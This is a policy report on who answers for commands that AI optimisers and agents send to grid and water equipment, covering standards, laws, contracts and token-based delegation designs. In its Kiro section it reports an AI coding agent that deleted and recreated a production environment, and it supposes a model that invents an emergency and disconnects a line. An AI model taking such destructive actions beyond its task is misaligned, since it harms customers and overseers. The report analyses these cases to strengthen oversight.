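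PER-003 does not, however, require certified operators to issue any command themselves. Automatic generation control has long sent signals to power plants while certified operators watched. The standard ensures that the transmission company can name the certified operator on shift at 02:10, but that person may never have seen the command. It also does not cover the staff of every power plant, where an optimiser might control a turbine directly.

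COM-002 covers how operators give orders. It applies to an Operating Instruction, which the glossary defines as "a command by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state, status, output or input of part of the Bulk Electric System (BES). A setpoint from the service account svc-volt changes the state of a substation, but read literally, the definition excludes it because operating personnel did not issue it.

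When an operator gives a spoken instruction to one other person, COM-002 requires the receiver to repeat it and the operator to confirm or correct it. If an operator tells a substation to hold 139 kilovolts and hears "149" in reply, the operator finds the mistake before any equipment moves. COM-002 has no equivalent step for a number that a program sends to a controller.

When an operator clicks "accept", the resulting command could count as an Operating Instruction, because the operator is operating personnel and the click changes a voltage. The repeat-back rule still would not apply, because no second person receives the command. The optimiser's proposal is easier to classify, because the glossary excludes discussions of options from Operating Instructions.

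An AI agent that writes messages could cause more confusion. Suppose it sends a power plant a request to raise output by 30 megawatts, in the control room's usual format. The plant's operator would see what looks like an Operating Instruction, although no person had given one. The transmission company should decide in advance whether plants may act on such messages, because COM-002 doesn't settle this.

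Another standard, TOP-001, requires a transmission operator to maintain reliability through "its own actions" or by issuing Operating Instructions. Commands from svc-volt most naturally count as the company's own actions. The company would then have to answer to NERC for the commands' effects on reliability, but it would not have to say which of its employees authorised them.

### Changes approved and proposed in 2026

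In March 2026, FERC approved new versions of 11 CIP standards, including CIP-004, CIP-005, CIP-007 and CIP-010, in Order No. 919. They become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter that falls at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Companies may switch earlier on one of three dates, the first of which was 26 November 2026, so for the next year and a half neighbouring companies may be following different versions.

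The new versions are mainly meant to accommodate virtualisation, in which several software-defined computers share the same hardware. NERC told FERC that the new versions would take change management "beyond a baseline-only configuration", because virtual systems are no longer tied to particular servers. This could make it harder for a company to ignore a new AI model just because its list of installed software is the same. But the company could still decide that the new model parameters have no effect on its security controls.

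The access rules still focus on people. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) discusses how much training personnel need if they only connect remotely. According to NERC's *CIP-005-8 Technical Rationale* (2024), the new remote access standard continues to apply its additional controls to Interactive Remote Access and vendor sessions.

Order No. 919 may do more for accountability through its treatment of exceptions. The new standards let a company depart from certain requirements when a system cannot meet them. For example, an old controller might not support individual logins. The company itself decides whether the system qualifies and chooses another protection. FERC objected that neither it nor NERC would know how often companies did this. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, collect the reason and the alternative protection for each exception, and report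 the totals every year. An investigator could then at least establish that a company knew its equipment had a gap.

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) concentrates on equipment outside the high- and medium-impact categories, which have stricter rules. It finds that this equipment now includes most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing. One of its main recommendations is to require multi-factor authentication for interactive remote access to low-impact systems. This would make it harder to impersonate an engineer but would not affect a program that logs in by itself.

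The Roadmap also recommends protecting control signals that travel over telephone companies' networks. Many utilities may still send these signals unencrypted. Integrity checks would confirm that svc-volt's command arrived unaltered, regardless of who had authorised it.

NERC plans to evaluate whether basic controls, including identity and access management and configuration management, should apply more consistently to all systems on the grid. This recommendation is less prominent but could matter more for service accounts. If it leads to new rules, low-impact sites might need records of their accounts and software for the first time. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a July presentation for NERC, scheduled the evaluation for the third quarter. Work on multi-factor authentication had already begun in May. The companies that NERC surveyed ranked attacks on AI tools 18th among 21 risks.

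NERC is also drafting requirements for third-party cloud services, the proposed 100-series standards. Buchanan reported that the project now had high priority and that informal comments were open until 21 August. These rules could matter for an optimiser that runs on a vendor's servers, because the Roadmap expects utilities and cloud providers to share responsibility for security. Sharing responsibility can make it harder to identify the individual accountable for a decision, so the final text would need to specify who approves changes to a model in the cloud.

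### Should an AI agent count as vetted personnel?

Some people in the industry want to change CIP-004 itself. In *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (Energy Central, February 2026), Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the CIP standards since 2013, describes a discussion among well-known grid security specialists about how, not whether, to extend the standards to AI. As Alrich understood them, they suggested something like treating AI agents as people who had passed the background check and completed the training. The agents could then have full electronic access to BES Cyber Systems.

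Alrich does not name these specialists or report their reasons, but CIP-004 suggests a possible argument for the idea. A company can currently give an agent write access with less paperwork than it needs for a new technician. If the agent counted as an individual, the company would have to keep an authorisation record for it, check that record every quarter, and meet a deadline when removing its access. Some requirements would be easier to apply to an agent than others.

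| Requirement for a person | Possible equivalent for an agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity | Check the credential and the model's version | Small, if each running copy has its own credential |
| Check seven years of criminal records | Review test results and known failures | A model released six months ago has little history, and its successor has none |
| Train before access and every 15 months | Test before access and every 15 months | A vendor that retrains the model quarterly could replace it four times between tests |
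| Check authorisation records every quarter | Include the agent's account in the same check | Small |
| Remove remote access within 24 hours of departure | Disable the credential | At 30 setpoints every five minutes, a faulty agent could send 8,640 in that time |

The record-keeping would carry over well and fill a gap. The requirements meant to predict how someone will behave are much harder to adapt.

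Alrich rejects the idea on those grounds. He argues that we accept the risks of a technology if we can assess them before using it and can rely on the supplier to fix serious problems or warn us about them. He thinks large language models fail both tests. Nobody can read a model's parameters to find out whether it might one day invent an emergency and disconnect a line. If it does, the supplier can block that behaviour but cannot be sure that a slightly different version won't appear later. He contrasts this with older expert systems, whose if-then rules an engineer can read.

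The point about repair is the stronger of the two. A technician who makes a dangerous mistake can explain it, and the company can retrain or dismiss them. If a model makes such a mistake, the company may have only a patch that worked on the examples the model's supplier tried.

As Alrich states it, the point about assessment would also rule out human operators and protective relays, because he says that the grid needs 100% certainty. No operator provides that, and a relay disconnected a healthy line during the 2003 blackout. Companies cannot audit a technician's mind either, so they rely on evidence of past conduct and limit the damage that one person can do. The argument is also specifically about large language models, and it is weaker against a numerical optimiser that gives repeatable answers and can only change voltages within narrow limits.

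His examples of AI causing harm add little. None involves a power grid, and he got most of them by asking Google's AI. They include chatbots that gave dangerous advice and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

A larger problem with the proposal is that vetting an agent would not make anyone accountable for it. A company can require a technician with access who opens the wrong breaker to explain the action, but if an agent with the same authorisation record did so, the company would have to find someone else to explain it. If NERC adopted the proposal, it would also have to require a named person to be accountable for each agent, a role that CIP-004 does not currently include.

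Alrich does not object to AI that only advises. He writes that if an authorised person follows a model's advice, none of the CIP requirements apply to the model, because the model itself cannot affect the grid within 15 minutes. This is his reading of the standards, not a NERC ruling. It seems sound when the model has read-only access and an operator really considers its advice, but less sound when the operator approves everything out of habit. It fails if the "advisory" product has write access.

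### What each rule makes traceable

The table applies the rules as they stood in December 2026 to svc-volt, for a company that had not switched early to the new versions. The rows for CIP-004, CIP-005, CIP-007 and CIP-010 cover the case where the company's systems are high or medium impact and outside networks can reach them.

| Rule | What it makes traceable | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
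| CIP-003: management | The named manager responsible for CIP compliance | Who answers for a bad command when there was no security failure |
| CIP-004: personnel and access | Which people have access, and that they passed their checks | Whether the quarterly check includes svc-volt, and who approved its write access |
| CIP-005: remote access | Active vendor sessions, including those between systems | Who authorised a session, and any command sent from inside the boundary |
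| CIP-007: accounts and logs | Types of generic account, authorised users of shared accounts, and recent logins | Which person or program sent a command, and what the command was |
| CIP-010: change control | Authorised changes to the recorded baseline | A new model or new limits that leave the baseline unchanged, and whether the model's choices are sound |
| PER-003: certified operators | The qualified people on shift | Whether any of them saw the command or could have stopped it |
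| COM-002: operating communications | Instructions from operating personnel | Commands that software issues by itself |

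## How responsibility is divided among operators, suppliers and managers

The North American electricity standards leave each company to decide who is responsible for a bad command from software. At the water utility, at least six parties were involved in the command that svc-opt sent to station 14 at 02:10. One was the integrator, the contractor that installed the optimiser and connected it to the SCADA server.

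Suppose an investigation into the burst main finds three causes. The pressure gauge was reading low. The model had reacted more strongly to low pressure since the supplier retrained it in August. The limit of 25 revolutions per minute every five minutes allowed a series of increases that an old main could not withstand.

| Party | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Shift operator | Whether to override station 14 or switch the optimiser off | The speed and pressure on the screen, but not that the gauge was wrong |
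| Control engineer | The limits on automatic changes, and their approval in March | The age of the main and the results of the tests before approval |
| Account administrator | The role and password of svc-opt | That the role covered 1,200 points when the optimiser needed 30 |
| Model supplier | The training data, the retraining and its release | How the new model reacted to faulty readings, if anyone tested it |
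| Integrator | How the optimiser connected, and which role it received | That the role was broader than necessary |
| Executive | The budget, the deadline and the number of operators at night | That software would be changing pump speeds, if anyone mentioned it |

The control engineer came closest to having both the power to prevent the burst and a reason to use it. But the engineer chose the limit in March, for a model that the supplier replaced in August. The supplier knew about the new model but didn't know anything about the pipe. The table does not include the technician who should have checked the gauge.

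### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can then predict its behaviour, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

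The argument applies to the number the model produced at 02:10, because nobody at the utility or the supplier could have predicted that it would propose 88%. But the engineer knew the limits on automatic commands, and could have asked whether the main would survive the worst sequence those limits allowed. Somebody can be responsible for letting an unpredictable program control a pump even if they could not have predicted what it would choose.

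The optimiser also doesn't learn between releases. The supplier retrains it and sends out a new version, which a person then decides to release. Matthias's argument applies more strongly to an AI agent that picks its own tools, because an engineer may be unable to list the kinds of harm it could do, let alone set a limit on each.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the result. Utilities faced this problem long before they used optimisers.

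Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their own fault. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top because this tends to produce a ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" and nothing follows. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation because this ignores the differences between the people in it.

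Under his test, the administrator and the integrator did not cause the burst at station 14, even though they made a serious mistake in giving svc-opt far too much access. The 02:10 command used one of the 30 points that the optimiser needed. The operator contributed only by failing to step in, and had no alarm and a misleading gauge. The engineer contributed and could have looked up the age of the main. The supplier also contributed, and its excuse depends on whether it tested the August model with faulty readings. The executive's part depends on whether a second operator would have noticed anything.

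The test narrows six parties to two or three if the utility has the necessary records, which many operators lack. When control is spread over many people, it helps to keep better records of who approved what, but the utility needs firmer limits on a program whose behavior nobody can foresee.

### Why the licence holder's answer is incomplete

Many lawyers would say there is no responsibility gap. The utility holds the licence to supply water, so it is responsible for what happens on its network, whoever or whatever sent the command. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such gaps depend on the arrangements people choose and are not an inevitable result of complex technology.

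This answer settles a good deal. The regulator knows whom to fine, householders know whom to sue, and a crew has to repair the main even if nobody understands the model or has untangled the six contributions.

It can be hard to determine who must explain the command, because the engineer who chose the limit may have left without recording why. Always holding the certified operator on shift accountable would not help, since that operator may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

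The licence also doesn't determine who learns from the failure. Suppose the supplier's August model runs at ten other utilities. If the first utility pays a fine, the supplier's engineers may never hear why. The other ten would then still have the same model and, quite possibly, old mains too.

A licence in the company's name does not give the operator authority to switch off the optimiser, or the engineer authority to reject a model. The operator needs to know in advance whether they will be reprimanded for switching it off at two in the morning, and the engineer needs to know whether they can reject a model when the project is already late.

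In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain their conduct to others, in the public accountability of officials, and in the duty to prevent harm. Penalising the licence holder addresses part of the blame gap but leaves most of the other three open.

The regulator can order the utility to name people for all these jobs, which is probably the best defence of the licence. But the regulator has to give that order before the main bursts, and the laws below impose only part of this requirement.

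### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

A disruption at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), led to a public argument like one the utility might have with its supplier. In mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, AWS engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One of them said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

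Amazon confirmed the disruption but rejected the explanation. It blamed user error, saying that a "misconfigured role" (incorrectly set access permissions) was at fault and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of the company's 39 regions. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

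The two sides also disagree about a second incident. In its published statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In remarks reported by The Decoder, the company was more guarded, saying that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

Amazon's account and the newspaper's are largely compatible. Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. The engineers also chose to let the agent work unsupervised, and the agent deleted the environment instead of making a smaller repair. Outsiders can be confident that an AI tool with excessive access was involved, but much less confident about why it chose deletion, because Amazon has not published its internal report.

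Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, the ones that customers rely on. This suggests that it saw the lack of a second reviewer as the weakness.

If a main burst, the optimiser's supplier could make the same argument as Amazon, that the utility was at fault because it gave svc-opt write access. But Amazon had built the tool, run the system and employed the engineers, and it could change all three. The utility and its supplier would be opposing parties to a contract, each with its own lawyers and only some of the logs.

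### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The detailed duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

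It is not obvious whether a pump optimiser is a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of activities such as "performance optimisation" and "automation", unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

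The supplier sells its optimiser to cut electricity bills, so it would naturally rely on the exclusion. The utility's engineers might point out that a wrong speed can burst a main and flood a street. On that reading, the same product could become high-risk once somebody gives svc-opt write access.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly supports that reading. It classifies an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow and "does not directly trigger changes". The draft also takes backup protection into account, so the case for treating the optimiser as a safety component is weaker if a separate relief valve would release the pressure before the main burst.

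Other parts of the draft favour the supplier, because they describe a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which an optimiser does not do. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the draft this way in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* and concludes that systems for improving performance, efficiency or cost fall outside the category unless they also have a direct protective function. But the Commission published the draft in May, before the July amendments, and guidelines cannot override the Act. An optimiser with write access therefore remains a borderline case.

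Under the draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, and human involvement cannot change this. If the optimiser would otherwise be high-risk, its supplier therefore can't avoid that category by adding an "accept" button that requires a person to approve the output.

Another condition in the draft could exclude many smaller utilities. A system counts as high-risk infrastructure AI only if a national government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Two neighbouring towns could run the same optimiser on similar pumps, and the Act's duties might apply in only one. The supplier may not know which, because a utility doesn't have to disclose its designation. The Commission suggests that a designated utility could instead require compliance with the Act in its purchasing documents.

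### The Act's duties and dates

If the optimiser is high-risk under the Act, the supplier must build it to record events automatically throughout its life. The utility must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, about twice as long as NERC's standards require for login records. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but they need not name whoever approved the operating limits.

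The supplier must also design the optimiser so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. The utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

This last duty concerns who may refuse a command. An operator who is afraid to switch off the optimiser doesn't have the authority that the Act requires. The duty to provide support may matter just as much, because one operator facing 360 proposals an hour can hardly be called supported. But the Act doesn't specify whether that operator, the control engineer or somebody else must explain a bad command afterwards.

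The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure. A householder with a flooded cellar therefore has no right under the Act to ask what part AI played, although someone refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk credit score does.

None of these duties applies yet. The July amendments moved the date for high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal water utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

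Because of the exemption, it matters whether retraining counts as a design change. Suppose the utility installs the optimiser in November 2027 and the supplier retrains it every quarter. The supplier could argue that each retraining changes only the parameters, not the design. If a regulator accepted that, the optimiser could run for years without the logging and oversight duties applying. A cautious utility would write those duties into its contract now.

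### Management duties under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cyber security, already applies through national laws in most member states. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors including energy, drinking water and waste water, but has no provisions specific to AI.

NIS2's rules on management apply more directly to the executive in the table than anything in the AI Act does. A utility's management body must approve its cyber security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training to understand them. Member states must ensure that managers can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. For the most important organisations, which NIS2 calls essential entities, authorities can seek to suspend a chief executive from managerial duties if milder enforcement fails. The maximum fine for these organisations must be at least €10 million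 or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The measures NIS2 requires include access control, asset management and supplier security. An executive who approved them could not easily defend a service account that can write to 1,170 unnecessary points by saying that the IT department handles accounts. However, managers have to approve the utility's general measures, not svc-opt itself, and NIS2 does not require the utility to name an owner for the account.

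NIS2 also covers incidents that involve no attacker. It defines an incident as any event that compromises data or the services that network and information systems provide, so a faulty update that stopped the SCADA server could count. A working optimiser's choice of a poor pump speed is harder to fit into this definition. The utility might have to report the disruption to the water supply, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that no system had been compromised.

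### British, Australian and American water rules

Outside the EU, water utilities are subject to a mix of rules on security, safety and resilience. The main rules differ in which suppliers they cover and how close they come to naming a responsible person.

| Law | Which water suppliers it covers | Who has to act | What it leaves open for svc-opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Those supplying at least 200,000 people | The company | Which person answers for the account |
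| Great Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | All employers | The company, and in some cases individual managers | Damage that puts nobody's health or safety at risk |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Systems with at least 100,000 water or sewerage connections | The responsible entity and its board | Who approved a particular command or its limits |
| US Safe Drinking Water Act, as amended in 2018 | Community systems serving more than 3,300 people | The utility | Nearly everything about individual commands |

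The British security regulations require a company to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to its systems and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach £17 million. Regulators assess companies against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, whose outcomes include clear roles and control over access. An inspector using the framework has good reason to ask who owns the svc-opt service account, but the regulations don't require a named owner. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the regime to large providers of managed IT services and to critical suppliers, which could bring some integrators under a regulator's oversight.

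The older safety law comes closer to holding individuals responsible. An employer must protect the public from risks to health and safety as far as is reasonably practicable, whether the risks come from an attacker, a worn valve or a model. If the company commits an offence through a director's or manager's consent, connivance or neglect, that person can also be guilty. A prosecutor could therefore ask whether the executive who staffed the control room with one operator had been neglectful. But prosecution follows the most serious failures and establishes guilt, so it is a poor way to find out who should explain a minor pressure surge before it turns into a major one.

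Australia requires more documentation in advance. The organisation responsible for a critical water system must have a written programme for managing risks to it, and its board must approve an annual report on that programme. The organisation must also identify its critical workers and give them access to critical components only after assessing them as suitable. Like NERC's personnel standard, this rule applies to people, so it doesn't require anyone to assess the suitability of an optimiser with write access, even though the optimiser may affect the pumps more than many critical workers do.

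American water law requires the least of the four on this point. A community water system serving more than 3,300 people must assess its risks every five years, including those to its computers and automated systems, and prepare an emergency response plan. It must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done both, but does not have to submit the assessment. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cyber security during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

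A town of 3,000 people therefore has no federal duty even to assess the risk of connecting an optimiser to its pumps. Larger American utilities must assess it, but the federal statute does not require them to log the optimiser's commands, name an owner for its account or tell anyone when the model changes. State law or a utility's insurer may add duties. CISA's guidance addresses many of these matters, but it is voluntary.

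### New York's inquiry into utilities' AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to submit an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, or by about 16 November. The companies must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls this an audit, though so far the commission has only required companies to report information.

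The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will report twice a year and must identify the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

The September coverage contains no findings about any utility. The commission opened the inquiry because, it warned, AI systems are susceptible to hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness". The uses companies and regulators mentioned at the time were mostly advisory or administrative. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, named customer service, inspections and mapping, and the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation near its lines. None of these examples involves software that sends commands to equipment.

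The inventory could still uncover some of these cases. The order defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so utilities must list both software that only advises and software that acts. The level of detail the commission requires will determine whether it can tell them apart. A water company could truthfully enter "pump scheduling, classical machine learning" without mentioning that the program's account can write to 1,200 points. The commission could fix that by also asking what each system's account may change and which person answers for the system.

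### What supplier contracts have to settle

Where the law does not settle who is responsible, the utility and its supplier often do so in their contract. Many of these contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know what utilities usually agree to.

A contract can affect who counts as the provider under the AI Act. A utility that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Buying an optimiser as an advisory tool and then giving it control of the pumps might be such a change. The July amendments require the original supplier to help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The supplier does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system. Product terms that say something like "for advisory use only" could therefore leave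 the utility with all the duties of a provider and no right under the Act to see how the model works.

The amendments also require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. This helps the optimiser's supplier get answers from a company whose model it builds on. This requirement gives the utility the same rights only if it is the provider.

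For ordinary purchases, the utility has to negotiate its own terms, and four of them bear directly on the 02:10 command:

- **Access.** The contract can require the supplier's staff to use personal logins for remote sessions, and to ask the control room before each one. The log would then separate their commands from the model's.
- **Update notices.** A term requiring notice of "new versions" may not cover a model retrained under the same version number. The utility should ask for notice of any change that could alter the proposed speeds, with enough time to test it and a right to keep the old model in the meantime.
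- **Logs.** If the list of proposals is on the supplier's servers, the contract should settle how long the supplier keeps it, how quickly the utility can get a copy, and what happens to it when the contract ends.
- **Liability.** Suppliers commonly limit what they will pay, for instance to one year's fees, and exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue.

Suppose the optimiser costs $80,000 a year, and the burst main floods 40 cellars, causing $15,000 of damage in each, or $600,000 in total. If the supplier's liability is capped at one year's fees, it pays at most $80,000, even if its August model was entirely at fault, and the utility or its insurer must pay the other $520,000. The supplier can reasonably argue that it could not sell software for $80,000 a year if each customer might cost it millions. But the cap also means that the party best able to test the model stands to lose little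 money if it doesn't.

The utility may gain more by negotiating for information than for greater supplier liability. A supplier that won't accept more liability may agree to notify customers of faults found elsewhere, which takes little effort and would have warned the ten other utilities about the August model. It may also agree to send an engineer to explain the model's behaviour after an incident. This would be useful even when the financial terms are settled, because the utility's own staff cannot explain why the retraining changed the proposals.

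A contract cannot remove the rights of people who did not sign it. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A householder can claim directly against the manufacturer of defective software for damage to private property, whatever liability limit the utility agreed to. The householder still has to show that the optimiser was defective and caused the flood, but if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The householder might learn more about the model that way than the utility could under its own contract.

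## Tying each command to a person

A contract can settle who pays for a flooded cellar, but it does not link the 02:10 command to a person. Security engineers have proposed several ways to make that link, which the table lists from loosest to closest.

| Proposal | What an investigator could learn about the 02:10 command |
|---|---|
| Accountable owner for the account | Who answers for svc-opt in general |
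| Separate identity for the AI system | Which copy and version of the optimiser sent it |
| Delegation by the operator on shift | Who was letting the optimiser act that night |
| Approval of the specific command | Who accepted a speed of 82% at station 14 |
| Two-person approval | Which two people accepted it |

The methods in the last three rows take up operators' time, so a utility can use the ones that tie a command most closely to a person for only a few commands. Delegation might be enough for changing a pump speed, while closing a valve that cuts off half the town might require two people.

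### An owner for every account

The easiest step is to record the name of one person responsible for svc-opt. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026), a short report on a conference held by the identity-software company SailPoint, lists assigning each agent a human owner among the next steps for businesses. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends a registry that stores each agent's owner, contact details, version and status. The coalition's contributors work for companies such as Google, Amazon and IBM, which sell the kind of identity systems the paper recommends extending.

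At the water utility, the control engineer who approved the limits on 9 March is the natural owner, because that engineer can explain them. The owner also needs, for example, notice of a new model before it runs and the authority to disable the account without asking anyone.

An AI agent can lose its owner when that person changes jobs. South (2025) describes a possible fix in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Many companies already use a protocol called SCIM to create and remove staff accounts when people join or leave. An experimental extension would let the same systems manage AI agents and record who owns them. When the engineer resigned, the utility's identity system could flag svc-opt as ownerless. The utility might allow 14 days for someone else to take over as owner, and return the optimiser to advisory mode if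 nobody did.

### A separate identity for each copy

CISA and its partner agencies ask operators to log AI under its own identity but do not specify how to create one. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard way to create one without a stored password. A service on the utility's network observes properties of the running program that it cannot set, such as where it runs and under which system account. If these match the properties registered for the optimiser, the service issues a credential that typically expires within minutes.

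This would rule out some of the four possible causes of the 02:10 command. Nobody could find the password for svc-opt in a configuration file, because there would be no password. The service would also reject the contractor's nightly script if the utility had registered the optimiser precisely enough to tell the two apart. But if the supplier's support engineer typed 82% into the optimiser during a test, the command would still go out under the optimiser's genuine credential.

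The Coalition for Secure AI suggests tying the credential to the model as well. A signed file, the model manifest, lists the model's version, its hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the model file) and the person who approved it. If the loaded model does not match the manifest, the agent cannot take high-impact actions. The parameters the supplier retrained in August would have a new hash even if the version number had stayed the same, so somebody at the utility would have to sign a new manifest before the optimiser could change another speed. North American change-control rules can miss this kind of update. The signature would show who approved the new model, but not whether that person had tested it with a stuck gauge.

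SPIFFE relies on control of the computers where the software runs, as South points out, so it suits an optimiser on the utility's own server better than one in the supplier's cloud. It also needs a helper program beside each agent to obtain and renew credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu, who use this method in their product, say the helper is the largest obstacle to adoption they have met.

### How delegation works

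In delegation, a person gives software recorded permission to act for them within stated limits. Many agents instead use impersonation, logging in as the person.

The usual tool for delegation is OAuth, a standard that gives software limited access to a system without giving it anyone's password. An authorisation server issues the software a token, which is a signed digital pass listing what the holder may do. An extension called token exchange can record two parties in one token:

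- The software sends the server a subject token, which represents the person, and an actor token, which represents the software itself.
- The server checks both and issues a new token, with the person in a field called "sub" and the software in a field called "act".

The receiving system can then check the permissions of both, which addresses the confused deputy problem. If an office planner entered a higher pressure on the optimiser's web page, the planner would appear as the subject, and the request would fail because the planner has no permission to change pump speeds.

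Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are short labels. A scope such as "pump-speed:write" would cover any speed at any station. Rich Authorization Requests, another extension, add a structured field for the exact operation, including the station and the value, so a token can permit only the operation in the command.

A token should also expire quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that delegation tokens last seconds to minutes, whereas a stolen password for svc-opt would work until somebody changed it. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a secret key matching the token, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

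### The 02:10 command with a token

Suppose that the water utility adopts this design and that its night shift runs from 22:00 to 06:00. The command would take five steps:

1. At 22:00 the operator, whose personal login is op-17, signs in with a password and a phone code and lets the optimiser adjust pump speeds until 06:00. The authorisation server issues a delegation token that only the live copy of the optimiser can use.
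2. At 02:10 the optimiser sends the server this token, its own short-lived credential and a request to set station 14 to 82%.
3. The server checks that the delegation is still in force and that both op-17 and svc-opt may change this speed. It then issues a command token.
4. The optimiser sends the command and the command token to the command gateway, a component between the advisory system and the control system that checks each command before passing it on.
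5. The gateway verifies the server's signature, compares the command with the token, forwards 82% to the SCADA server and logs the token's fields.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Authorisation server | Identifies the issuer |
| sub | op-17 | The person who delegated |
| act.sub | svc-opt, live copy | The software that is acting |
| aud | Command gateway | The only component that should accept the token |
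| scope | pump-speed:write | The general permission |
| authorization_details | Station 14, speed setpoint, 82% | The exact operation |
| iat and exp | 02:10:02 and 02:11:02 | Times of issue and expiry |
| jti | 0210-14 | A unique number, so that the gateway can refuse a second use |
| Custom fields | "Delegated, value not reviewed"; limits approved on 9 March | How the person was involved, and which approval set the limits |

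If someone copied this token at 02:10:30, it would expire in 32 seconds and could only set station 14 to 82%. The gateway would refuse even that command, because it had already accepted token 0210-14 once. Single use also limits a malfunctioning program. South notes that expiry times alone work poorly for fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations, since a faulty program could send thousands of commands in 60 seconds.

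The number of tokens is manageable because the structured field can list several operations, so one token could cover a whole run. The optimiser would then need 288 tokens a day, compared with 8,640 if each proposal needed its own.

At 22:00 the operator agreed to let the optimiser work within limits that the engineer had set in March. Without the custom fields, an investigator who saw "op-17" might assume that the operator had chosen or at least read the value. If operators cannot realistically refuse to delegate, recording their names makes them one more moral crumple zone, so the utility should also record who decided that the optimiser would run at night.

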